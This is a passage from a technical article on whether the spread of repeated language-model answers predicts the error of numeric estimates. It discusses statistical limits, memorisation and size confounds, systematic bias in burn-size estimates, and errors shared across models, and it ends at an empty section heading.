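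Real tests need many more items. If 8 of 10 estimates in a band are within tolerance, a 95 percent interval for the true share runs from 49 to 94 percent. With 80 of 100, it runs from 71 to 87 percent.

Choosing the threshold on the test items makes the result look better than it is. A rule that accepts a CV of up to 0.02, chosen after looking at the twelve foods, has a perfect record because it keeps only the rice and the almonds. But the protein bar's CV is just 0.01 higher, and another bar like it could easily pass.

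Trying several measures of spread and reporting only the best one also exaggerates how well spread predicts error. Suppose ten worthless rules each pick ten foods at random, and half of all the estimates are within tolerance. On average, the best of the ten rules will have 7.4 foods within tolerance, but only 5 when it is applied to new foods. Real rules pick many of the same foods, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the measure and the threshold on half of the items and reporting the results on the other half.

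### Why a perfect uncertainty gives a modest correlation

Even a perfect measure of uncertainty might not achieve a rank correlation above 0.4 with the actual errors. Uncertainty is how large an error is likely to be, but the test compares it with each estimate's one actual error. An estimate with a large uncertainty can be almost exactly right by luck.

Suppose the error of item $i$ is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\tau_i$, and that someone knows every $\tau_i$ exactly. The error is then $e_i = \tau_i Z_i$, where $Z_i$ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. Taking logarithms separates the two parts:

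$$\log|e_i| = \log\tau_i + \log|Z_i|$$

Let $s$ be the standard deviation of $\log\tau_i$ across items. The luck term, $\log|Z_i|$, has a variance of $\pi^2/8 \approx 1.23$ and is independent of $\tau_i$. The covariance between $\log\tau_i$ and $\log|e_i|$ is therefore $s^2$, and their correlation is

$$\frac{s^2}{s\sqrt{s^2+\pi^2/8}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\pi^2/8}}$$

If $s = 0.5$, about two thirds of the items have a $\tau_i$ within a factor of 1.6 of the typical value, and the correlation is 0.41. If $s = 1$, the factor is 2.7 and the correlation is 0.67. The rank correlations are slightly higher, at 0.46 and 0.69.

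Measured spread is also noisy, which lowers the ceiling further. Suppose a model's true spread is exactly proportional to $\tau_i$ and its answers are normally distributed. The logarithm of the measured standard deviation then has an additional variance $v_k$ that depends on the number of runs. It is 0.41 for three runs, 0.16 for five and 0.03 for twenty. The correlation becomes

$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{(s^2+v_k)(s^2+\pi^2/8)}}$$

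| Variation between items | 3 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs | True spread known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| $s = 1$ | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

A low correlation can therefore mean that spread predicts error poorly, that there were too few runs, or that the items do not differ much in difficulty. Correlations from different datasets are also hard to compare, because a dataset that mixes very easy and very hard items has a larger $s$.

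Grouping items into bands by uncertainty shows the practical value of the uncertainty estimates more clearly than a correlation does, because chance variation in individual errors averages out within each band. With $s = 0.5$ and perfect uncertainty estimates, the correlation between uncertainty and error is only 0.41, but the median error in the most uncertain quarter of items is more than three times that in the least uncertain quarter.

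### Spread compared with stated uncertainty

Asking a model how uncertain it is takes much less computation than repeating the question. In October 2026, *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* compared models' stated uncertainty with the spread of their repeated answers, using seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Z.ai. Its four datasets cover how well molecules dissolve in water (ESOL), how they divide between an oily solvent and water, how strongly they inhibit an enzyme called BACE-1, and how strongly they inhibit the main protease of the virus that causes COVID-19. All the values are logarithms, so the study measured spread with the plain standard deviation.

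Each model received a prompt listing between 30 and 1,000 molecules with their measured values, then predicted the value for a new molecule and gave a standard deviation. It did this three times for each of 150 test molecules per dataset. The three predictions were averaged, as were the three standard deviations. Seven models, four datasets and six sizes of example list gave 168 combinations to compare.

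The researchers also checked which values the models might have memorised. They searched seven public collections of training text for the test molecules and asked each model to recall the published values to three significant figures. For three datasets, they found none of the molecules in the text and no significant recall. For ESOL, however, about a third of the test molecules appeared in the text, six of the seven models showed signs of recall, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced 37 percent of the values it was tested on.

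On the three unmemorised datasets, the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, with a maximum of 0.46. If $s$ were 0.5, even a perfect uncertainty estimate would reach only 0.46, so these values may be closer to the highest achievable correlation than they appear. Spread ranked the errors better than stated uncertainty in only 8 of 126 combinations on these datasets, but in 24 of 42 on ESOL. For Sonnet 5.5 with 976 examples, the correlation with error on ESOL was 0.65 for spread and 0.40 for stated uncertainty.

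Partly memorised test data make spread look like a better predictor of error than it is. A model tends to repeat the values it recalls and get them right, while its answers scatter more and have larger errors when it has to work a value out. With 976 examples, Sonnet 5.5 had a typical error of 0.20 log units on ESOL molecules that at least one model had recalled and 0.40 on those that none had. Its stated uncertainty was also lower for the recalled molecules, but not by enough to match the difference in error.

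An extreme case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model recalls half of the values, and every recalled item has a smaller spread and a smaller error than every item it doesn't recall. Even if spread is unrelated to error within each half, the rank correlation over the whole set is 0.75. On new molecules, where the model can recall nothing, the correlation would be zero. A test on famous foods or textbook constants could be misleading about obscure ones in the same way.

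Combining the two signals did little on the unmemorised datasets. The study added the average stated variance to the variance of the three predictions, which gives the total variance when each run is treated as a distribution with its own centre and width. On those datasets, this changed the rank correlation by a median of 0.00 and raised it in 68 of 126 combinations. On ESOL, it raised the correlation every time, but by a median of only 0.03. Del and colleagues, who used questions with right and wrong answers, had gained much more by combining agreement with stated confidence.

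Testing with three calls is enough to show that stated uncertainty is the better choice when only three calls are possible, but not how well the models' true spread would rank the errors. At $s = 0.5$, measuring spread with three runs lowers the best possible correlation from 0.41 to 0.25, whereas averaging three stated uncertainties makes that signal more precise. Twenty calls might reverse some of the results. The 126 combinations are also not independent tests, because they reuse the same 450 molecules and each longer list of examples contains the shorter ones. A single correlation from 150 molecules is uncertain by about ±0.15.

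Ties are another problem when there are few calls. Depending on the combination, 0.7 to 33 percent of the molecules had three identical predictions and therefore a spread of zero. Stated uncertainties also tie often, with a median of 30 distinct values among 150 molecules. Keeping only half of the items can split a tied group, and the result then depends on the order in which the computer lists the tied items.

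The study avoids this by averaging over all possible choices of which tied items to keep. An item below the cut gets a weight of 1. If $m$ items are tied at the cut and only $r$ places remain, each gets a weight of $r/m$. The expected mean squared error is then the weighted sum of the squared errors, divided by the number of items kept. For example, if seven of ten foods have zero spread and only five can be kept, each of the seven contributes five sevenths of its squared error.

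The study measured how error changed when only the estimates with the lowest stated uncertainty were kept. On the antiviral dataset, with at least 60 examples, keeping the more certain half reduced the median language model's error by 16 to 32 percent, depending on the number of examples. For TabPFN, a prediction model for tabular data, the reduction was 33 to 51 percent using its own uncertainty. A different random choice of 30 examples could change the reduction for the same language model by up to 22 percentage points, so a small advantage in one test is weak evidence of a real difference.

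### When spread only tracks size or difficulty

Spread can appear to predict error because both grow with the quantity being estimated. Suppose a model's answers always have a standard deviation of 10 percent of the true value, and its estimate is always 20 percent too high. For meals with 10, 30, 60 and 120 grams of carbohydrate, the standard deviations are 1, 3, 6 and 12 grams and the errors are 2, 6, 12 and 24 grams. The rank correlation between spread and error is 1, but spread gives no information about relative error, which is the same for every meal. Sorting the meals by carbohydrate content would produce the same order without repeated runs.

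Absolute errors do grow with size in practice. *Accuracy of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek in Carbohydrate Counting* compared the four systems with clinicians' calculations and found rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.36 between a meal's carbohydrate content and the absolute error. For meals under 20 grams, every system was within 10 grams at least 96.7 percent of the time, but this threshold is lenient because 10 grams is more than half the carbohydrate in such a meal. For meals over 50 grams, ChatGPT was still within 10 grams 95.8 percent of the time, while Claude was off by more than 10 grams 45.8 percent of the time.

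Using the CV and the percentage error instead removes most but not all of the effect. An estimate that is too high lowers its own CV, as Gemini's burn estimates did, so some of the largest overestimates can look the most consistent. One useful check is to sort the items by the size of the estimate alone and see whether that ranks the errors as well as spread does. Another is to compare items with high and low spread within groups whose estimates are of similar size.

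With enough items, a partial correlation does much the same in one step. If $r_{SE}$ is the rank correlation between spread and error, and $r_{SQ}$ and $r_{EQ}$ are their correlations with the size of the quantity, the correlation that remains after accounting for size is

$$\frac{r_{SE} - r_{SQ}\,r_{EQ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SQ}^2)(1-r_{EQ}^2)}}$$

With $r_{SE} = 0.45$, $r_{SQ} = 0.8$ and $r_{EQ} = 0.5$, the partial correlation between spread and error, controlling for size, is about 0.10, so nearly all of their apparent link comes from size.

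Difficulty can produce the same pattern. In *When AI Advisors Agree*, Ramdowar (2026) studied 928 three-month price forecasts for 232 assets, mostly shares. Google's Gemini made each forecast under seven prompts, each telling it to reason in a different style, such as that of a sceptical accountant or an analyst of economic cycles. The spread is the standard deviation of the seven predicted returns, so it includes the effect of the prompt as well as randomness. The table divides the forecasts into four equal groups by spread and compares the error of the average forecast with the error of predicting no change in price. It also gives each group's average volatility, which is how much prices had fluctuated beforehand, scaled to three months.

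| Spread | Error of AI forecast | Error of "no change" | Past volatility | AI error divided by volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10.31 | 9.89 | 14.31 | 0.72 |
| Second | 13.14 | 13.09 | 16.91 | 0.76 |
| Third | 16.10 | 15.81 | 21.21 | 0.74 |
| Highest quarter | 21.05 | 21.15 | 30.03 | 0.77 |

All columns but the last are in percentage points. The AI's error doubles from the lowest-spread quarter to the highest, but the error of the no-change forecast, which ignores the AI, rises just as much. Gemini's forecasts varied more for assets with unstable prices, which are harder for anyone to predict. Once Ramdowar accounted for volatility and a few other features, no clear link between spread and error remained.

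Volatility was also a better filter than spread. Keeping the quarter of forecasts with the lowest spread reduced the average error from 15.15 to 10.31 points, while keeping the quarter with the lowest volatility reduced it to 7.97. This advantage disappeared when one of the four rounds of forecasts was excluded. Keeping the quarter with the lowest ratio of spread to volatility raised the error to 18.45 points, because dividing by volatility gives very volatile assets a low ratio.

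The comparison with the no-change forecast is limited evidence against the AI because it left little room for the AI to show skill, whatever its spread. Half of the AI forecasts predicted a change of less than 3.2 points, and the errors of the two methods can never differ by more than the predicted change. The unflattering result is more believable because Ramdowar founded the company that runs the forecasting platform.

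Whether agreement appeared to predict accuracy also depended on how the forecasts were combined. When at least six of the seven prompts produced forecasts in the same direction, the average forecast had the right direction 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 44.1 percent when fewer agreed. Using the majority direction instead of the average raised accuracy in the lower-agreement cases to 54.3 percent, which eliminated the advantage of high agreement.

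A spread that only tracks difficulty is still useful when there is no easier way to tell which items are hard. This is true of a regional stew, which has no equivalent of the past volatility figures available for almost any share. It is a mistake to treat the spread as evidence about the model's skill, or to run the model repeatedly when an existing number would sort the items by difficulty just as well.

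### Comparing items, not averages

Some studies report only average spread and average error for each model or nutrient, so they don't show which individual estimates to trust. In *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026) ran 25 models ten times each on materials science questions. Two tasks required numerical answers, including the band gap, which is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material. Without further training, the models gave very consistent answers that were often far from the measured values, with typical errors of 1.3 to 2.2 electronvolts for the models the paper cites. The paper calls this "confident hallucination" and warns that consistent numbers offer false reassurance.

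Extra training on examples made the numbers more accurate, but it made them more consistent in some cases and less consistent in others. For band gaps, variation between runs rose by 99 percent for GPT-4o, even as its accuracy improved, and fell by 92 percent for Zephyr-7B, a small model. On tasks answered in words, such as naming a material's crystal system, training improved both accuracy and consistency.

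These results are a good reason not to assume, when choosing a model, that the most consistent one is the most accurate. They don't show whether a given model's errors are larger on the materials where its answers vary more. A model with a typical CV of 2 percent and typical errors of 30 percent could still have its worst errors on the materials with the highest CV. The task also limited what spread could reveal, because the models saw only a chemical formula. A band gap also depends on the crystal structure, so some of the error came from missing information.

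*Text-based nutrient estimation by large language models* compared nine models with the Chinese Food Composition Table on 15 dietary components, with three runs each. Estimates of energy and several of the main nutrients were both accurate and stable. Accuracy was less consistent for vitamin A, zinc, iron and potassium, and some micronutrients varied more between runs. Even so, the study concludes that accuracy cannot be inferred from reproducibility. That is sound advice for choosing a model or a nutrient, but deciding which foods to check would require testing whether spread predicts error within each nutrient.

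### Which measure of disagreement works best

In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) compared 14 measures of disagreement on grading, a task with a limited set of possible grades. They had 14 models grade student answers to 14 questions, in subjects from chemistry to essay writing, using three styles of prompt. Each model graded every answer five times, and they compared the results with human grades.

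Four of the measures use only the grades. One counts the distinct grades, and another takes the share of runs that disagree with the most common grade. A third subtracts the gap between the shares of the two most common grades from 1. The fourth is entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of runs that gave grade $j$. Entropy is zero when all the grades match and grows as they spread over more values. The measures can disagree about the same five grades:

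| Five grades | Share that disagree | 1 minus the gap | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| 2, 2, 2, 1, 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.95 |

The share of answers that disagree is the same in the last two cases. Entropy is highest in the last case because it has three different grades, while the middle case is the most uncertain by the gap measure because two grades are almost tied.

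The other ten measures compare the written reasons for the grades, for instance by how many words they share. These did worse overall. Li and colleagues ranked all 14 measures for every combination of model, question and prompt, then averaged the ranks. For separating right grades from wrong ones, entropy came first with an average rank of 4.7, just ahead of the share of grades that disagree, at 4.8. The best measure based on written reasons averaged 7.0. A measure that always came first would average 1, so other measures often beat entropy.

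Which measure worked best depended mostly on the question, but also on the model. In a closer look at two questions, the grade-based measures worked better for the weakest model, while comparing the written reasons worked better for the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, whose reasons were more coherent. Average ranks do not show how well the leading measure works, because a measure can rank first even when all of them are poor.

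One of the benchmark's scores, the concordance index (C-index), suits quantities well. It measures how often, in pairs of items with different errors, the item with the larger error also has the larger uncertainty. A useless signal scores 0.5. In the table of twelve foods, 47 of the 66 pairs are in the right order, which gives a score of 0.71.

Entropy, the winning measure, suits quantities less well because it ignores distance. It treats grades of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3 exactly like 2, 2, 2, 2 and 0. Li and colleagues left out measures that use distance because the step from 0 to 1 on a grading scale may not equal the step from 2 to 3. A gram is the same size anywhere on the scale, so a standard deviation can use the distance between estimates. The benchmark therefore supports testing several measures on each new kind of question more than it supports using entropy for numerical estimates.

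### Whether spread falls when information is added

Another way to test spread is to vary how much relevant information the prompt contains. If spread reflects uncertainty, it should fall when the prompt supplies information that the answer depends on. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) takes this idea from statistics, where analysts fill in missing data several times with different plausible values. The more information is missing, the more the results should differ between the filled-in versions.

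The study used 400 questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. GPT-4o mini answered every question ten times with each of five amounts of the passage, from none to all of it. The intermediate amounts included only the beginning. Van Buuren measured uncertainty by the entropy of the ten answers and by the share that matched the most common answer.

Entropy rose steadily as text was removed from the passage, and was about 81 percent lower with the complete passage than with none. The share of the most common answer changed much less. In a subset of 148 questions that the model could answer reliably only with the passage, accuracy fell to 5 percent without it, but the most common answer still made up 52 percent of answers on average. Entropy looks good on this subset partly because high entropy without the passage was one of the criteria for including a question.

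The top share misses much of the change because it doesn't measure how the other answers are distributed. If five of ten answers match, the top share is 50 percent whether the other five are identical or all different, but the entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.50 in the second. When the model saw half of the passage, entropy explained only 24 percent of the variation in accuracy between questions, and the top share explained 19 percent.

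For numerical answers, the variance between runs replaces entropy. Someone estimating the protein in a stew could give a model only the dish's name, then add a list of ingredients, and then add their weights, asking five or more times at each stage. If the standard deviation fell from 5 grams to 4 and then to 1, the spread would be responding to relevant information. If it stayed the same, it would probably reflect something else, such as rounding or an ambiguous unit. This test does not require reference values, so it works even for foods that no laboratory has measured.

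Measuring the spread of answers cannot replace comparing them with true values, because answers can agree even when the information is missing. Without the passage, GPT-4o mini gave consistent but wrong answers to 41 of the 400 questions, all of which it answered correctly with the full text. One question asked what AFC stands for in a passage about American football. With the passage, the model correctly answered "American Football Conference" every time. Without it, the model consistently gave the name of Asia's football confederation. The entropy was zero in both cases.

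## Errors that repetition does not reveal

GPT-4o mini repeated its mistake about AFC because it did not have the passage. Models also repeat mistakes about material they are given, as three models did when Güler and colleagues gave them photographs of burns.

### Random and systematic error in burn estimates

For each of the 153 photographs, each model gave five estimates of the percentage of the image that the burn covered. People had outlined the burns by hand with advice from a burn expert, and the reference values came from counting the burned pixels in those outlines. The mean absolute error in the table is the average distance from the reference value, in percentage points.

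| Model | Mean CV | Mean absolute error, one run | Mean absolute error, average of five | Squared error removed by averaging | Random share of one run's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 18.76 | 17.82 | 19.9% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.9% | 12.30 | 10.08 | 38.0% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13.4% | 7.91 | 7.67 | 7.1% | 9% |

The last column follows from the split into systematic and random error. Averaging five runs reduces the variance to a fifth, so it removes 80 percent of the random part of the squared error and none of the systematic part. If averaging removed 19.9 percent of Gemini's squared error, the random part would be 19.9/0.8, or about 25 percent, of the total.

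Fable 5 was the most consistent and most accurate model, but only 9 percent of its squared error was random. The other 91 percent was systematic and would remain even after averaging an unlimited number of runs. Its five answers typically lay within 5 points of one another, while its average error was almost 8 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest coefficient of variation (CV) and gained the most from averaging, but about half of its squared error was also systematic.

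Much of the systematic error had a pattern: the estimates covered a narrower range than the burns did. Güler and colleagues fitted a straight line to each model's average estimates, where $x$ is the true percentage:

| Model | Fitted line | Estimate for a 10% burn | Estimate for a 60% burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $22.2 + 0.76x$ | 29.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $13.8 + 0.58x$ | 19.6% | 48.6% |
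| Claude Fable 5 | $10.0 + 0.65x$ | 16.5% | 49.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 overestimated small burns and underestimated large ones. Their fitted lines cross the true values at burns covering about 33 and 29 percent of the photograph, respectively. The paper concludes that every model followed this pattern, but Gemini overestimated nearly everything (148 of the 153 burns), and small burns by the most. Its fitted line stays too high until the burn covers more than 90 percent of the photograph, and the largest burn in the set covered 83 percent.

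Human readers can avoid this error. Güler and colleagues cite an emergency-department study of burned body surface in which another model's estimates rose by only 0.71 points for each one-point increase in the experts' value. The estimates of eighteen emergency physicians who rated the same images rose by 1.01 points.

The study did not test whether each model's errors were larger on the photographs where its answers varied more, so it cannot show which individual estimates to trust. The standard deviation of the five answers also grew with the size of the estimate (rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.83), so a test would have to separate the effects of spread and burn size.

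The most consistent model is not always the most accurate. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 people on a graduate course, who put each question to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, an average of 89 percent of GPT-4.1's runs gave its most common answer, compared with 82 percent for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. But the most common answer was right for 48 percent of questions with GPT-4.1 and 52 percent with the mini model. Even when at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's runs agreed, the answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

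Agreement was a better guide to correctness on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Its rank correlation with correctness ranged from 0.31 to 0.59, compared with 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA. Multiple choice may exaggerate agreement on wrong answers, because each question has only three of them and models tend to choose some positions in the list more than others. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 percent. Open-ended estimates can also have a strong systematic error, as the burn estimates show, even though there are no options to choose from.

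### Correcting a systematic error with reference values

Güler and colleagues corrected each model's scale by multiplying its estimates by a single constant. For each photograph, they divided the reference value by the model's average estimate, then used the median of these ratios as the constant. The constants were 0.53 for Gemini, 0.78 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.85 for Fable 5. To test the correction on photographs not used to calculate it, they computed each constant from 152 photographs, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for all 153.

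On these held-out photographs, the correction reduced the error of the five-run average from 17.82 to 8.42 points for Gemini, from 10.08 to 8.78 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 7.67 to 7.38 for Fable 5. For Gemini, the correction removed about ten times as much error as averaging had. For GPT-5.6 Sol, averaging removed more error (2.22 points) than the correction did (1.30 points).

Multiplying every answer by 0.53 reduces Gemini's error by more than half. It also scales the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so Gemini's coefficient of variation (CV) stays at 29.6 percent. A threshold on the CV therefore could not have detected the error that this correction removed.

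Correcting every estimate by the same constant works better for typical photographs than for extreme ones. On Gemini's fitted line, the correction lowers the estimate for a 60 percent burn from 68 percent to 36 percent, which turns an 8-point overestimate into a 24-point underestimate. Güler and colleagues also tried a correction with both a slope and an intercept, but it removed only another 1.2 to 2.8 percent of the original squared error, and most of the remaining error did not follow a straight line.

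This remedy requires reference values for the same quantity. When the models estimated the percentage of body surface burned, Gemini was too high by an average of 0.29 points, while Fable 5 was too low by 0.72 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.11. Applying a constant that shrinks estimates of the burned part of the photograph to these estimates would make the errors of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol worse. The held-out photographs also came from the same collection as the others, so it is unclear whether the constants would work for another hospital's photographs or a later version of the model.

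### Self-consistent errors

In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues use the term "self-consistent error" for a mistake that a model makes in every run. They recorded each model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning.

An error is more likely to be unanimous when there are fewer runs. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 95 percent of the time, five sampled runs will all contain it 77 percent of the time, while 15 runs will all contain it 46 percent of the time.

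Tan and colleagues tested nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, on questions about trivia and science, not quantities. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same trend, repeating a question will reveal a shrinking share of their errors.

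They then tested several error detectors on both kinds of mistake. The table shows how often each detector rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of ten sampled answers, grouped by meaning | 88% | 46% |
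| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 75% | 56% |
| The model's own probability that its answer is true | 79% | 66% |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal state | 89% | 75% |
| The same, plus a classifier that reads a second model's internal state | 92% | 83% |

Entropy inevitably failed on self-consistent errors, because those answers never vary, while right answers sometimes do. The other detectors do not depend on repeated answers, but they also did much worse on these errors, so the errors resemble right answers in more ways than their consistency.

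The remedy in the last row uses a second model, which reads the question and the first model's answer. A small classifier, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, uses the second model's internal state to predict whether the answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues combine its score with that of a similar classifier for the first model. The second model must have public weights, but the first may not need them. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the science questions, a classifier that used only the internal state of the larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 87.4 percent, while one that used Qwen's own internal state scored 82.5 percent.

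Tan and colleagues tried a second model because they had found that models seldom share these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

### Whether a second model reveals the error

The 9.6 percent figure leaves out cases where the second model gives the same wrong answer in most but not all of its runs. It also comes from a comparison with a much larger model. Other studies find considerably more overlap.

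In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five open models each question 25 times. They combined the answers in five ways, including a plain vote and a vote weighted by stated confidence, and none was consistently more accurate than a single answer. The four main benchmarks contain only yes-or-no and true-or-false questions. Two wrong answers to such a question always match, so these results cannot show how widely wrong numerical estimates would vary.

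Evidence on numerical answers comes from a separate analysis of MATH and AIME, where most answers are numbers. Each model answered 128 problems from each set 200 times. When a model's most common answer to a MATH problem was wrong, that answer made up 65 to 87 percent of its wrong answers, depending on the model. The range for AIME was 20 to 63 percent. On 53 percent of the MATH problems that several models got wrong, their most common answers were the same. Comparing models would not have revealed the error on those problems, but it could have helped on many of the others.

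When models estimate a quantity, they are less likely to give exactly the same wrong number, but they often err in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested ten small open models on 529 order-of-magnitude questions. Systematic error made up about 87 percent of the squared error on a log scale, and averaging answers from one model reduced the mean error by only about 6 percent. Combining one answer from each of five different models reduced the error much more, to 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.95 for the average member of the group and 1.80 for the best.

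The gain would have been larger if the models had not shared so many errors. The correlation between two models' systematic errors averaged 0.63. Some of this correlation could come from faulty reference values, such as one near $10^{90}$ for the number of a person's ancestors. Fortuna and Bertalanič therefore excluded 144 questions where the models' median estimate differed from the reference value by more than a factor of 1,000, which lowered the correlation to 0.41.

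That rule probably removes too much, because it also excludes questions where the reference value is right and the models share a large error, which are the cases of interest. It removed 27 percent of the questions, whereas an audit in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* flagged 5.5 percent as possibly mislabelled and found that mislabelling was not the main cause of the shared error. In that study, the errors of single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591. At that correlation, thirty answers from different models would be equivalent to about 1.65 answers with unrelated errors, compared with 1.1 for thirty from the same model.

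This correlation also limits what the gap between two models can reveal. Suppose the systematic errors of models A and B, $b_A$ and $b_B$, have the same variance across items and a correlation of $\rho$. If each model has answered often enough for random error to be negligible, the gap between their averages is $b_A - b_B$. Its correlation with A's error is

$$\mathrm{corr}(b_A,\; b_A-b_B) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

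The correlation between the gap and A's systematic error is 0.71 if the errors are unrelated, 0.54 if $\rho = 0.41$ and 0.43 if $\rho = 0.63$. Squaring these correlations shows that the gap accounts for 50, 30 and 19 percent of the variance in A's systematic error, respectively.

The gap is a worse guide to the error of the two models' average. Under the same assumptions, the gap and the average's error have zero correlation, because the contributions of $b_A$ and $b_B$ cancel. A wide gap is a good reason to distrust either model's number, but it doesn't show whether the average is too high or too low. It can still help identify items that are hard for both models.

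Shared errors also occur in practical estimates. In *Accuracy of AI-Based Nutrient Estimation from Standardized Hospital Meal Images*, every AI model overestimated fat on average, and fewer than 20 percent of each model's fat estimates were within 10 percent of the true value. If three models agreed on the fat in such a meal, all three estimates could easily be too high. The energy estimates in the study had almost no average bias.

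Different models' errors appear to be even more correlated in forecasts of uncertain events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation comes from chance in the outcomes, which even perfect forecasters could not predict. Two such forecasters would both give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, so their errors would be identical on every toss.

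A natural response is to choose a second model from a different developer, but this may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of open models judge whether claims were true. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

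$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose each model accepts 25 percent of false claims and the correlation $\rho$ between their errors is 0.36. Then 13.0 percent of false claims are accepted by both models. If the second model is replaced with an equally accurate one from another family and $\rho$ falls to 0.26, this share drops to 11.1 percent. If $\rho$ stays at 0.36 but the new second model accepts only 15 percent of false claims, the share drops to 9.3 percent.

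The real results are similar. When judgments were read from the models' internal states, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a different method of reading the internal states, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so accuracy and independence can also conflict.

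Other models have been more useful for choosing between answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), several models judged 12 candidate answers from Qwen3-235B to each question. On every benchmark, their choices were more accurate than a vote among the 12 answers, and the largest improvement was from 36.7 to 56.7 percent. The paper attributes this to errors that are less correlated between models than within one. But the method works only if one of the candidates is right, so a jury cannot pick a correct estimate if all of Gemini's estimates for a photograph are too high.

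Asking a second model the same question helps flag doubtful estimates and is usually worth the few extra calls. If the two models clearly disagree, at least one must be wrong, provided that both understood the question the same way. If they agree, the estimate is somewhat more likely to be right, but the increase is much smaller than it would be if their errors were independent.

### Scattered answers with an accurate centre

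A wide spread can also make a good estimate look unreliable. Fortuna and Bertalanič cite Francis Galton's 1907 report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The guesses were widely scattered, but their median was within 0.8 percent of the true weight, so a rule that rejected estimates with a wide spread would have rejected an accurate one.

Language models with more scattered answers can benefit somewhat more from averaging. Marin-8B, which had the most scattered answers to the order-of-magnitude questions, had an average error of 2.07 orders of magnitude with one answer, compared with 1.80 for the steadier Qwen2.5-7B. When 30 answers from each model were averaged, the errors were 1.69 for Marin-8B and 1.71 for Qwen2.5-7B, so choosing the steadier model would not have improved accuracy.

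Averaging reduces random error, so a user who plans to average many runs can tolerate a wider spread than one who plans to ask only once. But nobody can tell from the answers alone whether a stable average is as accurate as Galton's median.

A higher temperature can also cause false alarms. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to as much as 1.0 for four models, the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same question grew by 30 to 70 percent, but accuracy hardly changed. A threshold chosen at the lower temperature would have flagged more estimates at the higher one, even though about as many were wrong.

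### Questions with several valid answers

Answers may also differ because more than one of them is right. The population of Paris is about 2 million within the city limits and more than 10 million in the metropolitan area. A model that has learned both figures well might give one in some runs and the other in the rest, and the CV of its answers would be very high. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that every uncertainty measure it tested gave higher scores when a question had several valid answers, which made right answers harder to distinguish from wrong ones.

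The same study found that unclear questions can have the opposite effect, because models often settled on one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence. Their uncertainty was therefore lower than for questions they got wrong. For example, if a model asked for a city's population always gives the figure within the city limits, the spread is close to zero, but the answer is no use to someone planning a regional rail network.

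Clarifying the question helps to separate ambiguity from lack of knowledge. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), a second model compared several answers to each question and judged whether they differed because the question was unclear or because the first model lacked knowledge. When the researchers clarified the questions, uncertainty fell sharply for those judged unclear but barely changed for the rest. If estimates for the fish stew still range from 6 to 20 grams after the question specifies "per 100 grams", the model probably lacks the information.

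*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that combining the spread with a measure of ambiguity improved the prediction of errors, but its method requires training questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear.

### Signs of each failure

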